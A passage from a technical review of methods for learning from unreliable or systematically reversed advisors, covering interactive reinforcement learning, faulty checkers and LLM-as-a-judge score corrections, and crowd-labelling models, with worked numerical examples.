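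Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested REPaIR in a simulated task where a robot had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then declare the task finished. The robot earned 100 points for finishing correctly, lost 10 for finishing wrongly, and lost 1 for every other action. The simulated advisor gave correct feedback in a randomly chosen share of the states and wrong feedback in the rest.

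They added REPaIR to three learning methods: the policy shaping used in Advise and two versions of TAMER. TAMER-P follows the feedback with probability p, and TAMER-W multiplies the feedback by a weight w and adds the result to the action values. For each method, they compared the version with REPaIR against ten versions without it, each set to a different fixed level of trust. The table shows how many of those ten versions did significantly worse than the one with REPaIR and how many did significantly better.

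| States with correct feedback | Policy shaping: better / worse | TAMER-P: better / worse | TAMER-W: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 / 4 | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 |
| 20% | 6 / 0 | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 |
| 40% | 10 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 60% | 5 / 3 | 0 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| 80% | 5 / 2 | 0 / 4 | 3 / 3 |
| 100% | 6 / 3 | 3 / 5 | 1 / 6 |

REPaIR helped most when 40% of the states had correct feedback. No single level of trust suits that mixture. When all the feedback was wrong, four of the ten policy-shaping agents did better without REPaIR. These were probably agents with C set below 0.5, which reversed all feedback from the start.

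With policy shaping, REPaIR outperformed an agent with no advisor only when feedback was correct in at least 60% of the states. So it protected the agent from bad advisors, but there is little sign that it learned much from them.

REPaIR often made the TAMER agents worse when the feedback was perfect. Part of the reason may be that an action gets credit for the best episode it appears in, even if it contributed nothing. A flawless episode in the bin task earns 94 points. If the robot puts a fifth object in the first bin and takes it out again, it can still earn 92. A good advisor marks adding the fifth object as wrong, but x for that action is at least 0.98, so trust in the feedback is at most 0.02. With the lower threshold set at 0.05, REPaIR reverses the feedback.

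Kessler Faulkner and colleagues also had a robot arm learn to grasp a cup, with a camera system as the advisor. The system approved moves that brought the gripper closer to the cup. In a quarter of the positions, however, the gripper completely hid the cup from the camera, and the system could mark good moves as wrong. The robot's average score (the area under its learning curve) was 1,788 with REPaIR, 1,680 with C fixed at 0.8 and 1,027 with C fixed at 0.2. Each method had only five runs, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

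### When the agent's own estimates are wrong

Both methods evaluate the advisor against what the agent has learned from rewards. Early in training the agent has learned very little, so a good advisor can look like a bad one.

The advisor in the earlier example approved an action four times and condemned it once. Suppose this time that the action really is the best of four. If the agent has learned enough to give it a probability of 60%, Yamagata's procedure produces C = 0.79. An untrained agent gives each action 25%, and the same five judgements produce C = 0.20, because the agent considers the action probably wrong and an advisor who keeps approving it therefore seems unreliable.

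The errors partly cancel out across actions, because the advisor also condemns the three bad actions, and the untrained agent counts those judgements as correct. But if the agent settles on C = 0.2, it will have trouble discovering its mistake. After three net approvals of the best action, it takes that action about once in 190 visits to the state, and after ten, about once in three million, so it rarely sees the rewards that would show that the advisor was right.

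Weighting by the size of the action values reduces this risk, and in Pac-Man it was enough. But a large value shows only that rewards have reached a state, and the agent may still rank the actions there incorrectly. For example, an agent that has lost 500 points to a ghost several times has large values near the ghost, but may still not know how to escape. Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge that the weighting only works if the values start at or near zero.

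REPaIR has a similar problem before the agent's first success. In the bin task, a robot that immediately declares the task finished gets −10, and every other failure scores lower. Until the robot succeeds once, giving up at the start is therefore the best action on record, with x = 1. If the advisor correctly calls that action wrong, REPaIR will reverse the feedback. The first success raises the top of the scale to as much as 94, which removes the error.

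An agent that follows bad advice may take a long time to have its first success. In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert adapted REPaIR's comparison with rewards so that it could be used on recommended actions. Their simulated agent had to cross a grid with fires, and the advisor was correct in every state except one. When the advisor recommended random wrong moves in that state, the agent detected the inconsistency and learned faster than it did without advice. When the advisor always recommended the same wrong move, the agent learned more slowly than it did without advice. Comparing advice with rewards only helps once the agent has found a better action than the one the advisor recommends.

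Scherf and colleagues therefore added signs of hesitation, such as slow answers, as further evidence that advice may be wrong. This helped in simulation, where they assumed that wrong advice usually came with hesitation. It may not help with people who are confidently wrong. In an experiment with 28 volunteers, misleading colours led many to send objects to the wrong box. When nobody told the volunteers how the robot had done, they answered slightly faster when choosing a box (a median of 1.60 seconds) than on the simpler steps they mostly got right (1.81 seconds).

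Feedback is most valuable before the agent has learned much from rewards, but this is also when the agent is least able to tell whether to reverse it. An agent can partly overcome this problem by learning about the advisor in easy states, such as those one step from the goal, and applying what it learns to other states. This works only if the advisor makes similar errors in both.

The designer can also give the agent something other than reward to check feedback against. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) first trains a classifier on a small set of judgements known to be correct. During the agent's training, the method flips the new judgements that the classifier rates least likely. Agents learned successfully with up to 40% of the feedback wrong, but the method has to know the error rate. The tests kept that rate below 50%, so they show the method correcting an advisor who is mostly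 right. An agent with neither rewards nor verified judgements must compare advisors with one another, and Hosseini and colleagues found that extra feedback stopped helping when reversed advisors dominated the group.

### Starting from trust

*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025), a direct successor to Yamagata's method, initially assumes that advisors are good. It replaces the single estimate of C with a probability distribution, which starts as if each advisor had already given 90 correct judgements and 10 wrong ones.

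This protects good advisors from the agent's early mistakes, but it delays the discovery of bad ones. For an advisor with C = 0.2, the average estimate would take more than 130 judgements to fall below 0.5, even if the agent knew the correct answer to each. In practice the agent doesn't know the correct answers, and while it trusts the advisor, it will tend to treat whatever the advisor approves as correct.

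The method still worked in Pac-Man. Erskine and colleagues tested advisors with C of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and agents that estimated C did well with all four. Agents that assumed C was 0.8 got the best result of all when this was correct, but did poorly when it was wrong. An agent that already knows C should therefore use that value rather than estimate it.

In a simulation of insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, five advisors had C between 0.3 and 0.9, and the agent asked for feedback where it was most uncertain. A virtual adult's blood sugar was in the target range 89% of the time, compared with 61% without advisors. Four of the advisors were usually right, so the result doesn't show how much the agent gained from the fifth, whose feedback it should have reversed. All the advisors in these tests were also simulated.

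### Automatic checkers for language models

Developers now train language models on right-or-wrong feedback on a large scale. A model answers a mathematics or programming question several times, an automatic checker marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the answers marked right more likely. The checker's verdict is the reward, so the model has no second source to check the verdict against.

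Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when the checker makes mistakes. They define J as the share of good answers it approves minus the share of bad answers it approves. An advisor with C = 0.2 for both kinds of answer has J = 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. If p is the probability that the model gives a bad answer, their equation for its change during training is

dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p² (1 − p)²,

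where η is the learning rate and σ measures the spread of the verdicts. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is positive, bad answers die out, and errors by the checker only slow this down. If J is negative, bad answers take over. Rad and colleagues confirmed the change of direction by training a small model on Python problems with artificially corrupted verdicts.

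A positive J does not guarantee success in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checker errors. In one, the model Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with the verdicts flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with correct verdicts. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when only 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4.

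If the error rates are known, the training program can correct the verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes a 2020 method by Wang and others that uses an estimate of how the observed rewards are corrupted to construct a reward that is correct on average. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the program takes the verdict (1 for "right", 0 for "wrong"), subtracts the share of bad answers that the checker approves, and divides by J. With the inverted checker above, "right" becomes (1 − 0.8) / −0.6 = −0.33, and "wrong" becomes (0 − 0.8) / −0.6 = 1.33. On average, good answers then earn 1 and bad answers earn 0.

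Dividing by a negative J reverses the feedback, as a low value of C does in Advise. The correction also has the same weakness, because a J with the wrong sign makes the program reward bad answers. If J is close to zero, even a small error in the estimate can flip its sign, and the division greatly magnifies the noise in the verdicts. The developer therefore needs enough independently verified answers to establish whether the checker's J is positive or negative.

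## Learning what each recommendation means

A single number can describe an advisor who only says "right" or "wrong", but an advisor who chooses among several recommendations may use each one differently. The clockwise advisor at the junction is wrong every time, but a robot that knows only this can do little better than guess. To do better, it has to learn the advisor's table of errors or make an assumption that replaces most of the table.

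### A table for each advisor

BLADE, a reputation model by Regan and colleagues, learns a table for each advisor. The rows are the properties a seller can show in a transaction, such as delivering on time or late, and the columns are the ratings the advisor can give. The model allows for advisors who give good ratings to bad sellers, and for advisors who mean different things by the same rating.

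For each row, BLADE keeps a Dirichlet distribution, which in practice is a list of counts, one per rating. The estimated probability of a rating is its count divided by the row's total. Suppose every count starts at 1, so "satisfied" and "unsatisfied" both begin at 1/2. If the buyer knows a delivery was on time and the advisor rates it "unsatisfied", the estimate for "unsatisfied" in the on-time row rises to 2/3.

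Usually the advisor is rating its own purchases, and the buyer can't see how those went, so BLADE splits the count between the rows. The punctual seller from the earlier example delivered on time nine times in ten. With counts that start at 1, BLADE gives its next delivery a 10/12 chance of being on time. When the advisor first reports "unsatisfied" about the seller, BLADE adds 0.83 to the on-time row and 0.17 to the late row. Later splits also depend on which row makes the rating more likely.

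In all, the advisor rated this seller "unsatisfied" nine times in ten. Let u be the probability that it says "unsatisfied" after an on-time delivery, and v the probability that it says so after a late one. If we take the frequencies at face value,

0.9u + 0.1v = 0.9.

The ratings of one punctual seller can't distinguish a perfectly reversed advisor (u = 1, v = 0) from one who is unsatisfied nine times in ten whatever happens (u = v = 0.9), because both fit this equation.

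The advisor then rates an unknown seller "satisfied" nine times in ten, which a grumbler would rarely do. Since v can't exceed 1, u must be at least 0.89 by the equation. If the new seller delivered on time a share t of the time, the advisor would be unsatisfied at least 0.89t of the time. It was unsatisfied only 10% of the time, so t is at most about 11%. The new seller is therefore usually late, as BLADE infers, even though the buyer has seen very little of how this advisor rates late deliveries. These figures are rough because each seller has only ten ratings, and a second familiar seller who is usually late would let the buyer estimate v directly.

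In a simulated market, Regan and colleagues compared BLADE with the majority-based BRS and with TRAVOS, a model by Teacy and colleagues that discounts an advisor whose ratings don't match the buyer's own experience. The buyer dealt directly with 11 sellers, whose rates of satisfactory transactions ran from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. It then used reports from 20 advisors to estimate the rates of 11 other sellers it had never dealt with. Truthful advisors reported what they had seen, and deceptive ones reported the opposite.

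The errors of BRS and TRAVOS grew with the share of deceptive advisors, but BLADE's error didn't change. BRS and TRAVOS can be seen as versions of BLADE in which the table is fixed in advance, so that "satisfied" always means satisfactory. When Regan and colleagues replaced the deceptive advisors with noisy ones, all three models did equally badly. The deceptive advisors were an easy case for BLADE because they reversed every report, and a report could take only two values.

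### One number and eight actions

A full table for K actions has K(K − 1) free entries, or 56 for eight actions. In *Should I Trust You?*, Love, Ajoodha and Rosman replace these entries with one number, the advisor's reliability ρ. They call their method CLUE (Cautiously Learning with Unreliable Experts).

A CLUE agent faces a series of separate decisions. It observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, and an advisor may then name the action it considers best in that situation. The agent stores this advice for the next time the situation comes up. It also checks whether the named action has the highest value in its own estimates. If x out of n recommendations pass this check, the estimated reliability is

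(x + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, the two-outcome form of the Dirichlet, with both counts starting at 1.

To combine several advisors with Bayes' rule, the agent needs the probability of each recommendation for each correct action. If action a is correct, the advisor names it with probability ρ. That leaves a probability of 1 − ρ for the K − 1 wrong actions, and Love and colleagues assume that the advisor picks evenly among them. So the probability that it names one particular wrong action is

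(1 − ρ) / (K − 1).

The workshop paper has 1 − ρ here, without the divisor. This must be an error, because the probabilities of all K recommendations have to add up to 1, and with K = 8 and ρ = 0.5 they would add up to 4 without it. The paper also states that with one advisor the rule reduces to following the advice with probability ρ, which is true only with the divisor. A later poster by the same team, *Harnessing the wisdom of an unreliable crowd for autonomous decision making*, includes the divisor.

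The divisor can change whether a recommendation counts for or against an action. In the correct version, a recommendation multiplies the odds of the named action against any other by ρ(K − 1)/(1 − ρ). An advisor who is right 30% of the time among eight actions is well above chance, and each recommendation triples those odds. Without the divisor, the factor would be 0.43, and the agent would treat useful advice as evidence against the action.

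After pooling the advice, the agent takes the most probable action with a probability equal to its confidence, and otherwise acts on its own estimates. If the confidence is below a caution threshold, it ignores the advice. Love and colleagues set the threshold at 2/K, or 25% for eight actions. A single advisor who is always wrong rules out one action and leaves the other seven at 14% each, so the agent ignores the advice. Four such advisors who name four different actions would leave the remaining four at 25% each, which just meets the threshold.

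Love and colleagues tested CLUE on 100 randomly generated problems, each with 1,024 situations and eight actions, over 80,000 trials. They compared it with an agent that had no advice and one that obeyed all advice. With one advisor who was always right, the obedient agent learned fastest, and CLUE also beat the agent without advice. With one advisor who was always wrong, the obedient agent never learned to act well, while CLUE performed almost exactly like the agent without advice and so gained nothing from the advisor.

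CLUE did better with a panel of seven advisors, whose reliabilities ranged from 0 to 1, than with the single perfect advisor. Love and colleagues suggest that advisors who are almost always wrong can help by showing which actions to avoid. CLUE's final estimates for the panel cast doubt on that explanation. The last two columns of this table give the factor by which a recommendation should change the odds and the factor implied by CLUE's estimate.

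| True reliability | CLUE's final estimate | Correct factor | Factor from the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.114 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.184 | 0.78 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.291 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.467 | 7 | 6.1 |
| 0.75 | 0.645 | 21 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 0.750 | 63 | 21 |
| 1 | 0.820 | unlimited | 32 |

CLUE ranked the advisors correctly, but its estimates for the worst two ended up close to or above chance (0.125). It should have ruled out every action the always-wrong advisor named, but its estimate for that advisor barely lowers the odds of those actions. Its estimate for the 10% advisor makes that advisor's advice weak evidence in favour of the action named. With the correct formula, most of the panel's benefit must therefore have come from the good advisors, who together also covered more situations than one advisor could.

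The estimates are too moderate because CLUE, like the methods for right-or-wrong feedback, checks the advisor against the agent's own judgements, some of which are wrong early on. Even an advisor who is always right can score no higher than the agent's own share of correct judgements.

CLUE would also get little from the clockwise advisor, because it would use "east" only to rule out east.

### The price of a bigger table

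Suppose a learner in the door game knows that its advisor is either right nine times in ten or wrong nine times in ten. A mostly right advisor is nine times as likely as a mostly wrong one to give a right recommendation, so each right recommendation multiplies the odds that the advisor is mostly right by nine, and each wrong one divides them by nine. If the odds start even, they are 9^(r − w) to 1 after r right and w wrong recommendations.

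If the advisor is mostly wrong, its wrong recommendations will outnumber its right ones by three after fewer than four checks on average. That lead multiplies the odds that the advisor is mostly wrong by 729, so even a learner who starts out 99 to 1 sure that the advisor is honest will then consider it about seven times as likely to be mostly wrong as honest.

Weaker advisors take far longer to identify. If an advisor is either right 60% of the time or wrong 60% of the time, each check shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Reaching odds of 729 to 1 requires a lead of 17, which takes about 85 checks.

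These learners only have to determine the direction of the error. At the junction, a robot may know only that each of the clockwise advisor's words has a fixed meaning. It then has to work out four meanings. Each time it hears "east", it can pick at random from the directions it hasn't yet tried for that word, until one works. This takes an average of 1.5 failures per word, or 6 in total. A robot that assumes the advisor turns every direction by the same amount can apply what it learns from one word to the other three, so it averages only 1.5 failures in total. If the advisor is noisy, the robot has to repeat each trial many times.

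Some rows of the table also fill more slowly than others. If one action is correct only once in 100 rounds, 1,000 rounds provide about ten examples of what the advisor says when that action is correct.

### Reversed copies and translations

The robot at the junction sees only the result of the direction it takes, so it can't tell from a failure which direction was correct. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, and a contextual bandit problem if the learner receives some information before each choice. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses the advice as that information.

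In this set-up, each advisor gives every action a score between 0 and 1. The learner predicts an action's reward as a weighted sum of these scores and fits the weights to the rewards it has observed. Each weight represents how much the learner trusts an advisor, and it becomes negative if the advisor's high scores tend to go with low rewards. The most successful variant also explores actions on which the advisors agree or disagree in unusual ways, because its predictions are least certain for those actions.

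The main alternative is to choose among a fixed set of policies. The EXP4-IX algorithm gives each policy a weight and raises the weights of those that would have led to good rewards. If the set contains only "follow advisor 1", "follow advisor 2" and so on, the algorithm can do no better than the best advisor, which is of little use when all of them are consistently wrong.

Abels and colleagues therefore tried adding a reversed copy of each advisor, which ranks the actions in the opposite order. This doubles the number of policies. A larger set would contain every possible translation of each advisor's recommendations. With K recommendations and K actions, each advisor has K^K translations, because each recommendation can stand for any action. One of these translations turns each of the clockwise advisor's directions back by one step.

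A larger set takes longer to search. The measure is regret, the reward that the learner loses compared with the best policy in the set. For EXP4-IX, regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √(KT ln M), where M is the number of policies. With N advisors, the logarithm is ln N for the originals, ln 2N with reversed copies, and ln N + K ln K with every translation. For ten advisors, this gives:

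| Policies for each advisor | Logarithm with 4 actions | Logarithm with 10 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Follow or reverse | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Every translation | 7.8 | 25.3 |

The number of rounds needed to guarantee the same average loss per round grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of policies. With ten advisors, adding reversed copies therefore requires 1.3 times as many rounds as using the original advisors alone. Adding every translation requires 3.4 times as many with four actions and 11 times as many with ten. Computation is a more serious obstacle, because ten advisors and ten actions produce 100 billion policies. With a single advisor, the learner can avoid listing every policy by running a separate bandit algorithm for each recommendation, which gives a guarantee of the same order.

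In simulations by Abels and colleagues, reversed copies let EXP4-IX beat the best original advisor when the advisors' scores were worse than random, but only slowed it down when they were better than random. The method with signed weights usually did better than EXP4-IX in both cases, because it can combine several advisors instead of settling on one. It can reverse an advisor's ranking with a negative weight, but it can't learn that an advisor's "east" means "north".

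The experiments also used answers from real people, who judged whether smiles were genuine, how relevant web pages were to a topic, and which emotions a picture showed. Each run had four human advisors. The signed weights gave the best results for smiles and web pages, while a simple average did best for emotions, where the advisors were all fairly good. Many of the smiles and web pages had no verified answer, so a fifth person's answers were treated as correct. In those runs the method learned to predict that person's answers, which may also have been wrong.

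### Correcting a batch of judgements

Sometimes the learner only needs to know how many answers are right, not which ones. Suppose a judge marks a large batch of answers as correct or incorrect. Given its sensitivity and specificity (its accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers), the share it approves is

observed = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for the true rate gives

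true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Its denominator, J, also determines whether training with a faulty checker improves a model or ruins it.

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.3 has J = −0.5. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, the judge approves 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 35% of all its answers. The correction gives (0.35 + 0.3 − 1) / (−0.5) = 0.7, the true rate. A weaker model with 50% correct answers would get 45% approval from the same judge. The raw approval rates therefore rank the weaker model higher, and the correction puts the two models in the right order.

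The learner can also use the same two error rates to interpret a single verdict. When this judge marks one of the stronger model's answers incorrect, the answer has an 86% probability of being correct, compared with 40% when the judge marks it correct.

Someone has to check enough answers by hand to estimate the error rates. With 20 correct and 20 incorrect answers, the margin of error for this judge's J would be about ±0.27, so its sign would be clear. A judge whose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.45 has a J of −0.1, and it would take about 380 checked answers to establish that J is negative.

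With more than two categories, the learner inverts the whole table of errors instead of dividing by J. This isn't always possible, even if the advice is informative. For example, the junction advisor that tends to swap north and east says "south" 20% of the time, whichever direction is correct. If all four directions are equally likely to be correct, it says "north" and "east" 25% of the time each and "west" 30% of the time. These frequencies are the same if north and east are each correct 30% of the time, south 40%, and west never. So the learner can't work out how often west is correct, however many recommendations it receives. A robot that knows the directions are equally likely can still use each recommendation to choose better.

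### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers, and report the share the judge approves as the score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to these scores and add a confidence interval. In one of their examples, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 and approves 30% of the answers. If it has judged a very large number of answers, about 200 additional answers labeled by humans are enough to narrow the 95% interval to a width of 0.1.

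Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, misestimated the win rates of all six models studied, and the correction brought the average error close to zero. But if the aim is only to estimate a win rate, the human labels may be better used to measure it directly. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than one from the human labels alone. To reach that level, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 85%. Because the formula is symmetric, a reversed judge would also qualify if both were below about 15%.

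Lee and colleagues assume that J is positive. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, require only that it isn't zero, so their analysis of the correction also covers reversed judges. They recommend a different estimator, PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust the result:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the unlabeled answers − judge's average on the labeled ones).

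The best value of λ has the same sign as J. Suppose people have checked 100 answers and found 66% correct, while the judge with J = −0.5 approved 38% of these and 35% of another 900. The best λ is about −0.42. The judge approved a smaller share of the other answers, and because λ is negative, this raises the estimate to just over 67%. For a judge who marks at random, the best λ is zero, so the estimate is the human average. For the same judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by a J close to zero and magnifies every error in the data.

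The difference was large in tests on Chatbot Arena votes, where Claude Opus 4 competed with three other models. The two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, had J values between 0.14 and 0.46. With about 40 to 50 human labels per comparison, the 90% intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1, while those from PPI++ were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

PPI++ relies on the labeled answers being typical of the rest, as Lee and colleagues show for related estimators. If the labeled batch contains a larger share of correct answers than the rest, the estimate is biased. The Rogan–Gladen correction can avoid this bias because it uses only the judge's error rates for correct and incorrect answers, which can stay the same when the mix changes.

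A judge's error rates can also differ from one model to the next. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of the MMLU-Pro test. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its uncorrected scores wrongly put Gemma 13 points behind, and correcting them with one shared set of error rates for both models increased that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49.

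With separate error rates for each model, the Rogan–Gladen interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ ranked the right model first but overstated its lead, estimating it at 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with a confidence interval, before relying on any corrected comparison. When Mistral Large judged Gemma's answers, the interval for J ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so it was unclear from the labels whether the judge was slightly helpful, useless or slightly reversed.

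None of these three studies tested a judge whose J was clearly negative, so for such a judge the correction rests on algebra alone.

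## Learning when no answer is known to be right

The methods so far all require a way to check an advisor, such as rewards or a batch of verified answers. Suppose instead that the doors in the door game stay shut, so the learner never finds out where the prize was. The learner has two advisors, Cleo and Dan, who never name the same door in 100 rounds.

If the advisors make their errors independently, Cleo and Dan can disagree in every round only if one is always right and the other always wrong. Two guessers would agree about half the time, and so would a guesser and a perfect advisor. But the learner can't tell from the answers which advisor is which. The same 100 pairs of answers are equally probable whether Cleo or Dan is the honest one, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged. Another thousand rounds wouldn't help, but looking behind one door would identify the honest advisor and so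 settle every round, past and future.

Imperfect advisors pose the same problem. If one is right nine times in ten and the other is wrong nine times in ten, they disagree in 82% of rounds whichever of them is honest, so the rate of disagreement doesn't reveal which one to trust. Opening a door in one of those rounds shifts the odds on which advisor is honest by a factor of 81.

When advisors judge behaviour instead of naming doors, the sign ambiguity means that a truthful advisor under one goal and a reversed advisor under the opposite goal fit the data equally well.

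### What advisors reveal about each other

With a third advisor, the learner can work out how informative each advisor is, but still not whether it is more often right or wrong. An advisor's score is twice its reliability minus 1, so 1 means always right, 0 means guessing and −1 means always wrong. If the doors are equally likely to be correct and the advisors' errors are independent, the share of rounds in which two advisors agree, minus the share in which they disagree, equals the product of their scores.

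If Cleo is right 90% of the time and Dan 10%, their scores are 0.8 and −0.8, and the product is −0.64. A perfect advisor paired with one who is right 18% of the time would give the same product, so two advisors are not enough to determine the scores. A third advisor, Eva, is right 80% of the time and has a score of 0.6. Her product with Cleo is 0.48, and with Dan −0.48. Multiplying the two products that involve Cleo and dividing by the third gives (−0.64 × 0.48) / (−0.48) = 0.64, which is Cleo's score squared. Cleo's score is therefore either 0.8, which makes the reliabilities of Cleo, Dan and Eva 90%, 10% and 80%, or −0.8, which makes them 10%, 90% and 20%.

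Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, estimate workers' reliability from the correlations within triplets of workers. They prove that no method can do better in the worst case, and that the unavoidable error depends on the three most informative workers and on the mean reliability of all workers. The mean matters because the correlations among the three would be the same if each one's reliability had the opposite sign, so the correlations alone can't show which workers tend to be right and which tend to be wrong.

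### Crowd labelling

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to know how often the people who compile patient records make mistakes, without knowing the true entries. They used expectation-maximisation, which here alternates between guessing the true answers and re-estimating a table of errors for each observer. The survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the problem reduces to estimating these tables and how common each answer is, because Bayes' rule can then be used to infer the true answers.

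The outcome can depend on the first guess. Suppose the method starts from a majority vote among three observers. If two are always right and one is always wrong, it finds the correct tables at once. If two are always wrong and one is always right, every majority vote is wrong, so the method gives the two wrong observers perfect tables and concludes that the accurate one is always wrong. With more than two possible answers, the method can fail in more ways, because any relabeling of the answers fits equally well. Four directions can be labeled in 24 ways. If every advisor at the junction names the direction one step clockwise from the correct one, their answers look the same as those of a group that is always right.

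GLAD, the image-labeling model of Whitehill and colleagues, gives each labeler an expertise α and each image an ease β, and sets the probability of a correct label at 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)). Its prior for α, a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, favors positive values of α and gives each labeler an 84% chance of being better than a guesser.

Whitehill and colleagues collected 3,572 labels from 20 people who judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs were genuine. GLAD's conclusions matched those of certified experts for 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for a majority vote. When the researchers added artificial labels that tended to be the opposite of the truth, GLAD flipped them, while the accuracy of the majority vote fell steeply. But they added at most 750 of these labels, about a sixth of the total. In a separate simulation, they ran the method from 50 random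 starting points, and its accuracy barely varied. All 50 runs started with α between 0 and 4, so none began near the mirror-image solution.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, did test what happens when most annotators are wrong. Their model, Crowd-BT, ranks objects from people's comparisons of two at a time. It gives each object a score s and each annotator a probability η of reporting the true preference. η is near 1 for a good annotator, 0.5 for one who answers at random and 0 for one who is malicious or badly informed. The probability that an annotator prefers object i to object j is

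η σ(sᵢ − sⱼ) + (1 − η) σ(sⱼ − sᵢ).

Changing the sign of every score and replacing every η with 1 − η swaps the two terms and leaves the sum unchanged, so this model has a mirror image too.

Chen and colleagues simulated 100 objects and 100 annotators, who supplied 4,000 comparisons. They started Crowd-BT either with full trust in everyone (η = 1) or with each annotator's accuracy on five verified pairs. The table shows the share of all object pairs that each method ordered correctly. The "simple model" treats all annotators alike.

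| Annotators' average reliability | Simple model | Crowd-BT, full trust | Crowd-BT, five verified pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.909 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| 0.333 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| 0.166 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

At an average reliability of 0.333, Crowd-BT with full trust did worse than the simple model because it learned the crowd's errors more thoroughly. It recovered the ranking almost perfectly but in reverse order, so reversing its output would have raised its accuracy from 11% to about 89%. Five verified pairs were enough to prevent this reversal. The result at 0.5 looks surprisingly good for a crowd with no majority either way. This sample of annotators probably leaned slightly towards the truth, since even the simple model scored a little above one half.

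Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, replace η with a coefficient that can be negative. The program can then move each coefficient smoothly through zero instead of trying every possible division of the users into honest and reversed ones. More recently, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use such a model to learn the items' scores and the workers' reliability together.

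### How TriTrust-PBRL works

Hosseini and colleagues study agents that act on what they have learned. Learning preferences backwards is worse for such an agent than for a document ranking, where the reversal is easy to spot and correct. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, learns a signed trust value α for each advisor. A neural network assigns a reward to each step of behaviour, and, as before, the advisor prefers stretch 1 to stretch 2 with probability σ(α(R₁ − R₂)), where R is a stretch's total reward. The program adjusts the network and the trust values together to make the observed preferences as probable as possible.

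Write Δ for R₁ − R₂, and let y be 1 if the advisor prefers stretch 1 and 0 otherwise. For one comparison, the gradient of the training loss with respect to α is

(σ(αΔ) − y) Δ,

and training moves α in the opposite direction. Suppose the network currently puts stretch 1 ahead by 2 points and α is 0, so that σ(αΔ) is 0.5. If the advisor prefers stretch 1, the gradient is −1 and α rises. If the advisor prefers stretch 2, the gradient is +1 and α falls, and an advisor who keeps doing this ends up with a negative α.

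For a noisy advisor, the upward and downward pushes on α cancel out on average. If this advisor's α has drifted up to 1, the model gives stretch 1 a 0.88 probability of being preferred, but the advisor chooses it only half the time. The average gradient is then (0.88 − 0.5) × 2 = 0.76, which pulls α back towards zero.

An advisor earns trust by agreeing with the network's current ranking. If that ranking is backwards, honest advisors lose trust and advisors who give reversed advice gain it.

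Doubling every reward and halving every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data don't determine the scale of either, and the trust in a consistent advisor can grow without limit. In TriTrust, Hosseini and colleagues therefore pass each trust value α through the tanh function, which squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and then divide by the largest resulting absolute value. Raw values of 2, 1.5, 0.1 and −1.8 become 1, 0.94, 0.10 and −0.98.

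The advisor with trust 0.10 is close to useless but still has about a tenth as much influence on the reward network as the most trusted advisor. TriTrust multiplies each advisor's influence by a further weight, proportional to the absolute value of its trust, which reduces that fraction to about a hundredth. The reversed advisor keeps its influence because its trust of −0.98 is large in absolute value.

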